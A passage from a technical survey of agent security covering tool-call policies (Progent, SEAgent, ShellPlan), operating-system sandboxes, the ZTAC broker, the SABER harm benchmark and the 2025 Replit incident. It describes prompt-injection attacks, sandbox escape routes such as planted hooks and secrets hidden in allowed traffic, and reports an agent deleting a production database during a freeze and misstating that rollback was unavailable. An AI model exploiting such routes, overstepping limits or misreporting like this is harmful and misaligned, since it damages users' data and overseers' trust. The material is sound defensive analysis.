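*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a policy language for rules of this kind. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list or match text against a pattern. Forbid rules take priority over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. In the notation used above for Claude Code, it permits exactly *P* − *D*. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an explanation so that the agent can continue another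 way.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The policy allows Slack messages only to the user's own account and has no rule allowing the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the forwarding and the agent still posts the summary.

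Writing a policy by hand for every request would take too much work, so a language model drafts one from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the old and new sets of permitted calls. Progent applies the change automatically if the new set lies within the old one, and otherwise the change needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests below, only 6% of updates needed approval.

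In tests on two prompt injection benchmarks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defence, in which a model chose which tools to keep for each task and removed the rest, blocked fewer attacks on AgentDojo and reduced task completion more. It could not allow some uses of a tool while blocking others.

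Those headline figures come from runs in which Progent approved every proposed expansion, to simulate a careless user. The solver's protection against unapproved expansion therefore had no effect, and the figures measure how well the model writes policies. With a fixed initial policy, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent, arguing that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and that automatic updates depend on the model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses the second objection, because a deceived model can propose a wider policy but can't apply it without approval. The approver may still accept the wider policy. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions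 a task needs, such as a seller's text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer its product.

### Rules on what led to a call

A rule that checks each call separately can miss harm that comes from a sequence of calls, as when an agent reads a private key and then copies it into an issue comment. A rule that checks the comment's text would catch this only if it recognised the key.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control to address privilege escalation. Under mandatory access control, programs can't change the central policy that governs their access. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trusted or personal. It also records how information passes between users, agents, tools and databases,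 and checks these paths against its policies before each tool call.

One policy blocks a sensitive write or execute action if unfiltered outside material came earlier on the path. Another stops an agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Policies can also check arguments, for example that a recipient belongs to a trusted domain. SEAgent tries the most specific policy first and allows a call if none matches, so a forgotten policy lets through calls that should be blocked. Progent blocks unmatched calls, so a forgotten allow rule stops legitimate work.

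SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% without protection to zero. The rate with SEAgent was also zero on an extended version of InjecAgent, another injection benchmark. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then checked. The researchers also wrote the policies for the kinds of attack they tested.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-use tasks, to measure how much it interfered with normal use. SEAgent wrongly flagged only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The share of correct calls rose slightly on tasks with one tool or with three or more, but fell from 79.27% to 71.34% on tasks with two.

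Coding agents would probably run into the Wikipedia problem more often. Fixing a bug usually means reading an issue that someone else wrote and then editing code. If the issue tracker counts as an unfiltered outside source and editing counts as moderately sensitive, the policy against injection would block the fix. Trusting the tracker would allow the fix but would also let through an instruction hidden in an issue. SEAgent gives each tool fixed labels, so it treats a colleague's issue the same as a stranger's.

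### Running exactly what was checked

Progent and SEAgent work best with tools that have clearly separated arguments. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes ShellPlan, which brings similar precision to part of the shell. Normally, a harness interprets the command text to judge it, then passes it to a shell, which interprets it again. ShellPlan converts the command once into a structured plan, checks the plan and runs its programs without a shell.

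ShellPlan checks commands against an allow list that covers options as well as programs. For 20 common utilities, including read-only git commands, the list specifies which options are accepted and how many files or other values may follow them. ShellPlan passes anything not on the list to a person for approval. It repeats the check after filling in variables and file patterns, because these can change the arguments. It leaves any operating-system sandbox in place, whatever it decides about a command.

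Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has approved. Li also proves limits on which programs can start and which files they can write, assuming that the specified utilities behave as described and that the system outside the workspace is trustworthy. The second proof doesn't cover commands that run project code, such as test suites, and Li's threat model excludes file confidentiality.

Li compared agents with and without ShellPlan on ten harmless tasks, using ten models. No one was available to give approval, so any command ShellPlan didn't accept failed, and the agent had to find another way.

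| Models | Completed without a gate | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| All ten | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Four of the ten tasks were designed to require shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and these accounted for 15 of the 19 lost completions. The frontier models completed all six standard development tasks with or without the gate. The smaller models were less able to rewrite a command after a refusal. In the same experiment, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate and in none with ShellPlan, whose checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task.

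Li also replayed commands from recorded coding sessions. ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one set and none of 108 in the other, where every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Li suggests adding support by keeping track of the current directory.

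## Confining an agent to a workspace

A workspace boundary limits what a process can do while it is running, so it can stop a build script from writing to the developer's home directory even if nobody anticipated the write. Rules on tool calls, by contrast, have to identify a harmful request before it runs. The protection a workspace provides depends on where the operator draws the boundary and which processes it covers.

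### What the agent may write, read and contact

People often speak of a workspace as one directory, but an operator has to decide separately which files the agent may write, which it may read and which network destinations it may contact. Let *W* now stand for the files the agent may create, change or delete, *V* for the files it may view, and *N* for the destinations it may contact. The permitted effects are

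*X* = {(write, *o*) : *o* ∈ *W*} ∪ {(read, *o*) : *o* ∈ *V*} ∪ {(contact, *o*) : *o* ∈ *N*},

and the boundary holds if *R* ⊆ *X*. Running a program needs no set of its own, because whatever the program writes, reads or contacts also has to be in *X*.

In the project directory example, a tight boundary would include only the project directory in *W*. *V* would add the compilers and libraries that programs need, and *N* would contain the server that the build script downloads packages from. The private key would be inaccessible.

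Products that limit an agent to its workspace differ on all three sets. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions* for Codex, and CodeBuddy's documentation for its coding agent.

| Product and setting | May write | May read | May contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandboxed shell | the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds | most of the computer | domains that the user or a rule has allowed |
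| Codex, workspace-write mode | the current directory and temporary directories | files across the computer | nothing |
| Codex, example "workspace-only" profile | the workspace | the workspace and the files that common tools need | nothing |
| CodeBuddy Code, sandboxed shell | the working directory | the whole computer, apart from certain directories | approved domains |

OpenAI deliberately gave Codex's workspace-write mode wide read access, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*. Development tools sit in many places on a disk, so an operator who narrows *V* has to work out what those tools need. OpenAI's example profile first denies access to the whole disk and then allows a minimal set of folders such as `/usr/bin`.

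If *V* is wide, shell commands can read the private key, and its secrecy depends on *N*. When Anthropic introduced the Claude Code sandbox, it argued that file and network limits are both necessary. A compromised agent could send private keys out if there were no network limit, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limit.

Products also differ in what they protect inside the workspace. Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only. Git keeps the project's history there and has to write to it to make a commit, so committing presumably needs approval. Claude Code protects the parts of `.git` that can make git run other programs and leaves the rest writable.

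### Path checks inside a tool

A harness can enforce a workspace in the code of its file tools. When the model calls a tool to edit a file, the tool checks the path and rejects the edit if the path is outside the allowed directory. But the operating system may resolve a path that appears to be inside the directory to a file outside it.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published exploits against coding agents to this gap. In one case, six coding assistants could write to a file in the user's home directory because a project file was a symbolic link to it. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so the edit appeared to be inside the project.

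A reliable check therefore has to find the actual file before it decides. Commey's own system does this as follows:

1. It joins the requested path to the workspace directory and follows any symbolic links, as the operating system would.
2. If the call would create a file, it adds the missing parts of the path as written, but refuses any reference to a parent directory.
3. It refuses the call unless the result is inside the workspace.
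4. It compares the result with the operator's rules, ignoring upper and lower case, because macOS by default treats `.ENV` and `.env` as the same file.
5. It records the number by which the file system identifies the file.
6. To open the file, it walks down from the workspace one directory at a time and refuses any symbolic link. For a read, it also checks that it has reached the file it recorded.

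The last step guards against a change between the check and the use, such as another process replacing a directory with a link. Hard links give one file several equal names, and following the path doesn't reveal the other names, so the system requires approval for a direct read of such a file.

Claude Code's read rules apply to slightly more than the read tool. Freitag found that the agent also left denied files out of directory listings. But no path check in a tool restricts the programs that the shell starts.

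The University of Vermont points out that a read limit in Claude Code's sandbox settings does not apply to the built-in read tool. To restrict both the read tool and sandboxed commands, an operator can write a permission rule that denies the read tool access to a path. Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's limits.

### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox also restricts the build script and every process the script starts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits whenever one of these processes makes a system call, such as a request to open a file.

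On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. The harness writes a profile, a list of clauses that allow or deny operations on particular paths and connections, and starts the command under it. When the command or one of its child processes tries to open a file, the kernel finds the file's real path and applies the last clause that matches. Commey notes that symbolic links don't get around these clauses, but a hard link can, because it is a second real name for the file. Apple has deprecated the program that applies Seatbelt profiles, but agent sandboxes still rely on it.

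On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, which starts the command in new namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of parts of the system. Bubblewrap builds the command's file tree from chosen directories, some read-only and others writable. The command can't reach a directory left out of this tree because no path leads there.

Seatbelt and Bubblewrap differ in how they protect files that don't exist yet. A Seatbelt rule can deny a write to a path where no file exists, because the kernel checks the path when the write happens. Bubblewrap sets up the file tree before the command starts, so on Linux, Claude Code puts an empty, read-only placeholder wherever a missing file needs protection and removes it after the command ends. If someone kills the session before then, the placeholder remains and can stop later settings from saving.

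Linux also offers Landlock, a kernel feature that limits a process to listed directories and everything below them. According to Commey, it can't exclude individual files inside an allowed directory. An operator who allowed the whole project directory, for example, couldn't use Landlock to block access to the database token inside it. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback for systems where bubblewrap can't run normally, and OpenAI says Codex refuses policies it can't enforce on those systems.

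Seccomp, another Linux mechanism, filters system calls by type. Codex uses it by default. In Claude Code it is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. A sandboxed command that reaches a powerful service through such a socket may get that service to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic's example is Docker, a program for running containers, whose socket effectively gives access to the whole host.

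Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows and runs commands there without one. Codex has its own Windows sandbox. It starts commands with reduced permissions, which their child processes inherit.

### Limits on network destinations

File limits can't distinguish one website from another, so both products can send network traffic through a proxy. Claude Code's sandbox gives a command no direct route to the network. Environment variables direct the command to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested host name against the allowed and denied domains, and connects only if the name passes. It also refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, unless the operator has allowed those addresses.

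Programs that ignore these variables can't connect, even to an allowed host. According to Anthropic, such programs include most database drivers. In the project directory example, a sandboxed command could therefore read the database token but usually couldn't use it to log in to the database.

By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list. It also warns against allowing broad domains such as `github.com`, which can receive data from many people. An operator who needs a firmer limit can supply a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

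Codex has two easily confused network settings. One lets commands use the network, and the other limits that access to chosen domains. OpenAI states that commands can contact any address if an operator turns on access without the limit. Turning on only the limit has no effect, because the network stays off.

### Containers and virtual machines

An operator can also put the whole harness inside a boundary. Anthropic compares the options for Claude Code:

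| Approach | What it encloses | What separates it from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed shell | shell commands and the processes they start | Seatbelt or bubblewrap |
| Sandbox runtime | the whole Claude Code process, with its file tools, local connector servers and hooks | Seatbelt or bubblewrap |
| Container | the same | a file tree and network of its own, on the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | the same | a kernel of its own |

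A container starts from an image, a prepared file tree with the programs the agent needs. The operator mounts selected host directories into it. In the project directory example, the operator could mount the project but not the private key, so that no tool inside the container has a path to the key. This makes *V* narrow from the start, whereas the usual sandboxed shell starts with most of the computer and excludes parts of it.

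Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a process escape its container. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on virtual hardware, and Anthropic recommends virtual machines for operators whose security policy requires that separation.

Neither arrangement protects what the operator puts inside the workspace. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep secrets away from their hosted agents. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues more limited credentials for use inside it.

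Some designers put a boundary around an existing agent because they would otherwise have to rebuild it. Pirch and colleagues call such systems wrappers and give Nvidia's NemoClaw as an example. The agent runs in a secured environment and keeps its features, and the wrapper's developers don't have to add checks throughout someone else's code.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it's turned on but can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. An organisation can make Claude Code exit instead.

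With the sandbox on, commands can write to the locations in the table above, except for certain protected files within them. These include Claude Code's own settings, the files that start hooks or connector servers, shell start-up files and editor configuration. Anthropic protects them because a command able to change them could widen its own permissions or start a program outside the sandbox. Users can't exempt a single protected path without switching off all the sandbox's file limits.

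Sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the operator denies access. Anthropic offers a setting that blocks access to most personal files outside the working directory. On Linux, an operator can also mask a credential so that a command can use it without being able to read it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to allowed hosts.

The list of allowed domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks for approval when a command needs a new domain. In the mode that skips approval prompts, however, the sandbox doesn't stop commands from contacting unlisted hosts unless the operator has made the list strict.

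In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described the working directory as the only place where commands could write by default. By October, the defaults also included a temporary directory and any directories the user had added to the session, and the list of protected files had grown.

Codex applies its sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes:

| Mode | What Codex can do |
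|---|---|
| read-only | inspect files; edits and commands need approval |
| workspace-write | read files, edit within the workspace and run routine local commands; the network is off by default |
| danger-full-access | anything the user's account can do |

The recommended mode in Codex is workspace-write for folders under version control and read-only for others. According to UT Austin's slides, the mode determines what the agent can touch, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask for approval.

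OpenAI is also testing permission profiles as a replacement for these modes. The built-in profiles are similar to the modes, but an operator can write others that restrict reading, such as the "workspace-only" example above. Codex ignores the profile if any loaded configuration file sets an old sandbox mode, unless the organisation's managed settings require profiles. An operator who writes a profile to hide the private key could therefore lose that protection because of an old setting left in another file.

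### The condition for a guarantee

To guarantee *R* ⊆ *X*, the operator must either put every tool inside the boundary, including any file tools and connectors that a shell sandbox doesn't cover, or give each tool left outside its own equally reliable check.

The agent can also leave something behind that acts later. Suppose it edits the build script inside the sandbox, and the next day the developer runs the script in an ordinary terminal. The script now has all the rights of the developer's account. Let *F* be the set of effects that programs outside the boundary later bring about because of what the agent wrote. Effects outside the workspace are impossible only if

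*R* ∪ *F* ⊆ *X*.

Protected paths are meant to keep *F* small. A settings file matters here because the harness applies it at the next start, outside the limits in force when the agent wrote it. Anthropic describes a case in its sandbox runtime, which has to let Claude Code write to its own configuration directory. Unless the operator denies writes to the sensitive paths there, a session can leave behind hooks or connector servers that run without a sandbox at the next launch.

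No fixed list of paths can cover every file that someone might run later, so OpenAI advises treating writes to scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive. To meet the condition fully, the developer would have to either run the project inside the boundary too or review the agent's changes before running them elsewhere.

### A broker that checks objects

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), is designed to meet both parts of this condition. Its threat model is an attacker who already controls the model, the harness and any code they run, and who may have planted files in the workspace. ZTAC runs on macOS and has 3,164 lines of trusted code, excluding libraries.

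The agent runs in a cell, a sandbox from which it can't directly open project files, use the network or start programs. It can do these things only through a broker, a separate program that acts for it. Even to read a source file, the agent must send the broker a signed request. The broker verifies the signature and resolves the request to a particular file, program or network address. It then allows the request, refuses it or holds it for approval. If the request is allowed, the broker carries out only the operation it resolved. It also keeps a signed record of each request. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, because the agent has no other way to reach these resources.

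When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in another sandbox with limits generated from the same policy. The program can write to the workspace, but it can't contact the network or start further processes. The sandbox also blocks access to any file that the agent would need approval to access directly, because a running program can't request approval.

To limit *F*, the default policy holds writes to many files that other programs run or follow as instructions, such as editor tasks and agent hooks. Some developer tools recognise a directory by its contents, whatever its name. The policy therefore names the files that make such a directory active, so renaming the directory doesn't evade the rule.

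Commey tested five configurations on 74 scripted attacks, 46 ordinary operations and seven longer workflows:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for approval | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool allow list | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allow list with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
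| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Both parts of the condition affected the results. In ten attacks, the agent's own process bypassed the broker. All ten succeeded when Commey removed the cell, and none did with it in place. Another eight attacks planted a file for a program outside the sandbox to run later. All eight succeeded against the command sandbox, while ZTAC blocked three and held five for approval.

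The comparison somewhat favors ZTAC. Eleven of the attacks target signed requests or approvals, which the simpler configurations don't have, so these configurations fail automatically. The command sandbox failed to stop 45 of the other 63 attacks. Commey also built that sandbox to approximate deployed products and gave it no protected paths. Claude Code's current sandbox does protect editor settings and some git files from shell commands, so it would probably stop a few more of the attacks.

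Commey replayed ten publicly disclosed incidents, reproducing the mechanism of each without running the affected products. These replays are stronger evidence because other people found the weaknesses. The allow list stopped none of the incidents, and the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for approval.

In practice, a reviewer would decide whether the 14 attacks that ZTAC held for approval could run. When Commey removed the approval step and let all sensitive requests run, 18 more attacks succeeded.

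Both attacks that defeated the full system disguised a secret in traffic to an allowed address. Reading the secret and contacting the address were both in *X*, and a boundary that defines allowed files and destinations separately can't exclude the combination. Commey suggests either tracking where data goes after the agent reads it or never giving one cell both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

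Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC while building the tests, and seven were mismatches between a name and the object it was assumed to refer to. In one, an approval to read a harmless file remained valid after the file's name came to refer to a secret. Commey fixed all eight, but extending the tests kept revealing new aliases. Since this problem kept appearing in a system designed to address it, ordinary path checks probably contain similar gaps that nobody has found.

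The delay is small. A request that does no work takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds, about nine-tenths of which is spent on authentication, including writing a log entry that prevents replays. Starting Python takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. But the broker handles one request at a time, so many agents sharing it would have to wait for one another.

The loss of function is a bigger drawback. Under ZTAC, workflows failed when they created a virtual environment (a separate set of Python packages for one project), ran a build with child processes, or committed edited files without staging them first. The build script in the project directory example would also fail, because it has to download packages and would normally start a compiler. Commey calls the ban on child processes blunt, but part of the protection against changes made between check and use depends on it.

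The tests used one small Python project and scripted requests instead of actions chosen by a model. Commey has not built the Linux version of the program sandbox. Someone also has to maintain the list of rules for files that run later. If the agent edits a test or build file, only a review of the change can distinguish a useful edit from a harmful one, because path rules cannot.

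## What a workspace boundary leaves exposed

A boundary that meets the condition *R* ∪ *F* ⊆ *X* prevents every effect outside *X*, during the agent's session and later. The agent can still do harm if *X* permits a harmful effect, or a set of effects that are harmful together. It can also do harm if the condition fails because one of its tools works outside the boundary or another program later runs something the agent wrote.

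### Harm to files the agent may change

In the project directory example, *X* lets the agent write anywhere in the project, so it can delete the uncommitted work without crossing the boundary. A stronger sandbox would not prevent this.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cause harm while working on a project. Each of its 716 tasks ran in a fresh Docker container with source code, configuration files and git history. The model received an ordinary request, a shell and sometimes other tools. Any changes its commands made lasted for the rest of the run.

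Every task contained a hazard:

- In 289 tasks, a project file or a tool's output included malicious instructions.
- In 186 tasks, there was no attacker, but the agent could choose a risky way to do the job, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do.
- In 241 tasks, the request sounded reasonable, but a README, a code comment or a configuration file showed that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

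Hu and colleagues judged each run by what the agent did. They used rules to compare its commands and tool calls with harmful patterns listed for the task, and to check the container for effects such as destroyed files, leaked data and changed access rights. They then used a language model to look for harm the rules had missed, including harm from several steps that each seemed harmless. The model could add violations but not remove those the rules had found.

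The main measure is

harm rate = harmful runs ÷ (all runs − incapable runs).

A run is incapable if the agent did no harm but either failed at the task or refused it even though there was a safe way to do it. Leaving these runs out prevents a model from getting credit for doing nothing.

| Model | All tasks | Malicious instructions | Risky shortcuts | Warnings in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
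| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| GLM-5 | 71.0% | 63.7% | 66.3% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4% | 72.7% | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.4% | 69.4% | 64.0% | 85.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.7% | 67.2% | 65.2% | 87.8% |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 75.4% | 74.2% | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.1% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 85.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77.0% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 85.6% |
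| Qwen3.5-35B | 77.3% | 76.4% | 67.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest harm rate, but about 47% of its runs were still harmful. It completed 31.0% of its runs safely, justifiably refused in 7.7%, and was incapable of completing the task in the other 14.5%.

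Across all models, the harm rate was almost as high without an attacker (68.3%) as with malicious instructions (70.1%). Much of this harm would therefore remain even with better defences against prompt injection. Hu and colleagues attributed 47.7% of harmful runs to a misunderstanding of the task.

More capable models weren't always safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed from lack of capability in far fewer runs than DeepSeek-V3, but it had a higher harm rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that getting further with a task gives a model more chances to do damage.

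These rates don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work, because the researchers put a hazard in every task. They also counted a run as harmful even if the agent only recommended an unsafe action. They used their own simple harness, which lacked the permission rules of a product such as Claude Code. When they repeated 100 of the tasks with two other harnesses, the average rate changed little, from 70.5% to 67.8% and 68.0%.

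A tighter boundary might have prevented some of the violations, such as sending data to an outside address. It could not have stopped an agent from damaging files it needed to edit for its task.

The remedy for damage inside the workspace is to keep a copy that the agent can't change. Codex does this for committed work by making the `.git` directory read-only, so a sandboxed command can't delete the history. Claude Code leaves most of that directory writable, so a developer who wants the same protection needs a copy elsewhere, such as on a server where the agent can't overwrite it. Neither approach protects uncommitted work.

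The developer can also give the agent its own copy of the project and merge the changes after reviewing them. A separate clone protects both the original files and their history. A git worktree, a second working directory attached to the same repository, protects only the files because it shares the main repository's `.git` directory. Anthropic lets sandboxed commands in a worktree write to that directory so that commits work.

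User approval could catch some destructive commands, but a sandbox often replaces it. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if they change a file that the edit tool would need approval to change under the session's permission mode. Commands that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical path still go through the usual permission checks.

### Secrets that the agent can read and send

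A private key is at risk if the agent is allowed both to read it and to contact a package server. To protect a secret, an operator therefore has to make sure either that the agent can't read it or that every network destination the agent can reach is one the operator would trust with it.

The general problem predates AI agents. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading anything else, but the program may still send its owner the data it was given. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

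Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three types of channel. The last column of the table applies them to the project directory.

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | the program writes a file that its owner reads later | the agent copies the key into a source file that the developer later publishes |
| Legitimate | the program encodes data in the bill that its owner receives | the agent puts the key in a request to the package server |
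| Covert | the program varies its load on the system, and another program measures the effect | a sandboxed program does the same |

A confined program that never calls any other program can't leak anything, but Lampson thought banning all such calls was impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill in advance from a published price list.

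An operator can rarely do the same for an agent, because the agent composes its own requests and their content depends on the task. The two attacks that defeated Commey's broker used a legitimate channel, hiding a secret in traffic to an allowed address. Lampson also suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. Such a limit protects a large customer database better than it protects a private key, because a key is short.

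Keeping secrets out of *V* is therefore the more dependable remedy. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task requires. Ideally, a program outside the agent's reach issues short-lived tokens on demand. NVIDIA also recommends destroying and rebuilding long-lived sandboxes, for example every week, because secrets and private code from earlier projects build up in them.

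Claude Code's credential masking follows the same approach. It gives a command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value. According to Anthropic, this works only if the proxy decrypts traffic, and the operator should specify which hosts may receive each credential, because otherwise the proxy will send the real value to any allowed host. An operator can also mask only the part of a file that matches a pattern. If nothing matches, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable on Linux, so a mistake in the pattern could expose the secret.

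Limiting network access also helps. NVIDIA recommends a short list of allowed destinations and trusted DNS servers, since a DNS lookup can itself carry data out.

Relaxing either file or network limits can also weaken the other. An operator can switch off the file limits in Claude Code's sandbox but keep its list of allowed domains. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then change settings or start-up files to give itself wider access the next time something loads them. The domain list applies only inside the sandbox, so it would not restrict a program that those files start outside it.

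### Files that run later

When the developer runs a build script that the agent has edited, the script can affect files outside the workspace, even though the agent stayed inside it throughout its session.

Lampson's rule for direct calls is that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. A file that runs later works like a delayed call, so the rule would require the developer to run it inside a boundary as well.

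Vendors instead make some of these files read-only within directories the agent may otherwise change. The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's published lists of these read-only files.

| Files in the project | What later uses them | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Codex's workspace-write mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent settings, hooks and connector definitions | the harness | read-only | `.codex` and `.agents` directories read-only if they exist |
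| Git hooks and git configuration | git | read-only | read-only, with the rest of `.git` |
| Editor settings | the developer's editor | read-only for two families of editor | not on the list |
| Shell start-up files | a new terminal session | read-only | not on the list |
| Source code and build scripts | the developer, colleagues and build servers | writable | writable |

Other programs load the read-only files automatically, so a developer may never choose to run them or look at them first. Git hooks, for example, are programs that git starts at events such as a commit. If the agent could add one, git would run it at the developer's next commit, with the developer's full permissions. Agents also rarely need to change these files to fix a bug, so protecting them rarely interferes with ordinary work.

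Protecting files does disrupt some work. In Claude Code, for example, merging or switching branches fails if git has to replace a protected file. The developer can then run the git command in another terminal or approve running it outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to protect configuration files, limit network destinations and limit writes outside the workspace. It would bar an agent from changing its configuration files, wherever they are stored, even with a user's approval. Users would have to edit these files by hand. NVIDIA would let users approve most other writes outside the workspace, but each write would need a new approval.

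NVIDIA gives two reasons for the stricter rule. Hooks and local connector servers often start outside the sandbox, so an agent that can define one can escape. A harmful hook committed to a shared repository can also affect everyone who clones it. NVIDIA bases its advice on its red team's experience and presents no measurements. The guidance covers only prompt injection attacks, not harm from an agent's inaccurate output.

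NVIDIA's list of files to protect includes instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which agents read at the start of a session. Text planted in one of these files can steer every later session, even if it contains no code. Anthropic's list of protected files in the project directory does not name `CLAUDE.md`. Protecting the file would also stop the agent from using it to record what it has learned about a project.

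A list of protected paths can also miss files created after the session begins. Anthropic explains that its sandbox runtime, which encloses the whole harness, builds the list only once on Linux, at launch. If the agent then clones another repository into the project, the runtime doesn't protect that repository's hooks. On macOS, the runtime covers new repositories too.

Build scripts and source code have to stay writable because changing them is often the task, so the developer still has to confine them or review the changes. A colleague who later clones the project gets some protection from Claude Code, which asks whether to trust a folder when someone first starts an interactive session in it. It also requires separate approval for connector servers defined in the project's files, although some sessions skip that prompt. These checks cover only Claude Code's own files, so the colleague's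 build tools will run a harmful script without asking for approval.

### Records on outside services

A workspace boundary limits which files an agent can use and which network destinations it can reach, but the agent may still be able to change records held by a service it is allowed to contact. If the agent sends a database server a command to delete a table, the network limit can only permit or refuse the connection. It doesn't check the deletion, because the server carries that out.

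An incident in July 2025 shows how much damage this can do. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a browser-based platform for building and running software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to systems in use. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

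Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback (restoring an earlier state) and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Other parts of the story are less certain:

- **The freeze.** Fortune describes no technical control that enforced it. Lemkin complained that the agent ignored "all orders", which suggests that the freeze was at least partly an instruction to the model.
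- **The agent's motive.** The agent wrote that it had panicked. Lemkin posted the chat, according to Tom's Hardware, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.
- **Who recovered the data.** Fortune reports that Lemkin did so manually. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, credits Replit.
- **Whether rollback was available.** The agent told Lemkin that it would not work, and Lemkin later said this was wrong. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already offered rollback, including for database changes. The passage it quotes refers to the development environment, so it doesn't settle whether rollback covered the production database.

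The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page describes a database that an AI agent reportedly deleted. A sandbox around the agent's files would not have protected the database while the agent could send it commands. It makes little difference that the database was part of Replit's own platform rather than a third party's service.

The incident resembles the tasks in which Hu and colleagues hid a warning in the project. They note that a database reset can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. Models did worst on those tasks, with an average harm rate of 82.5%, so an operator should not rely on an agent to notice which database it is using.

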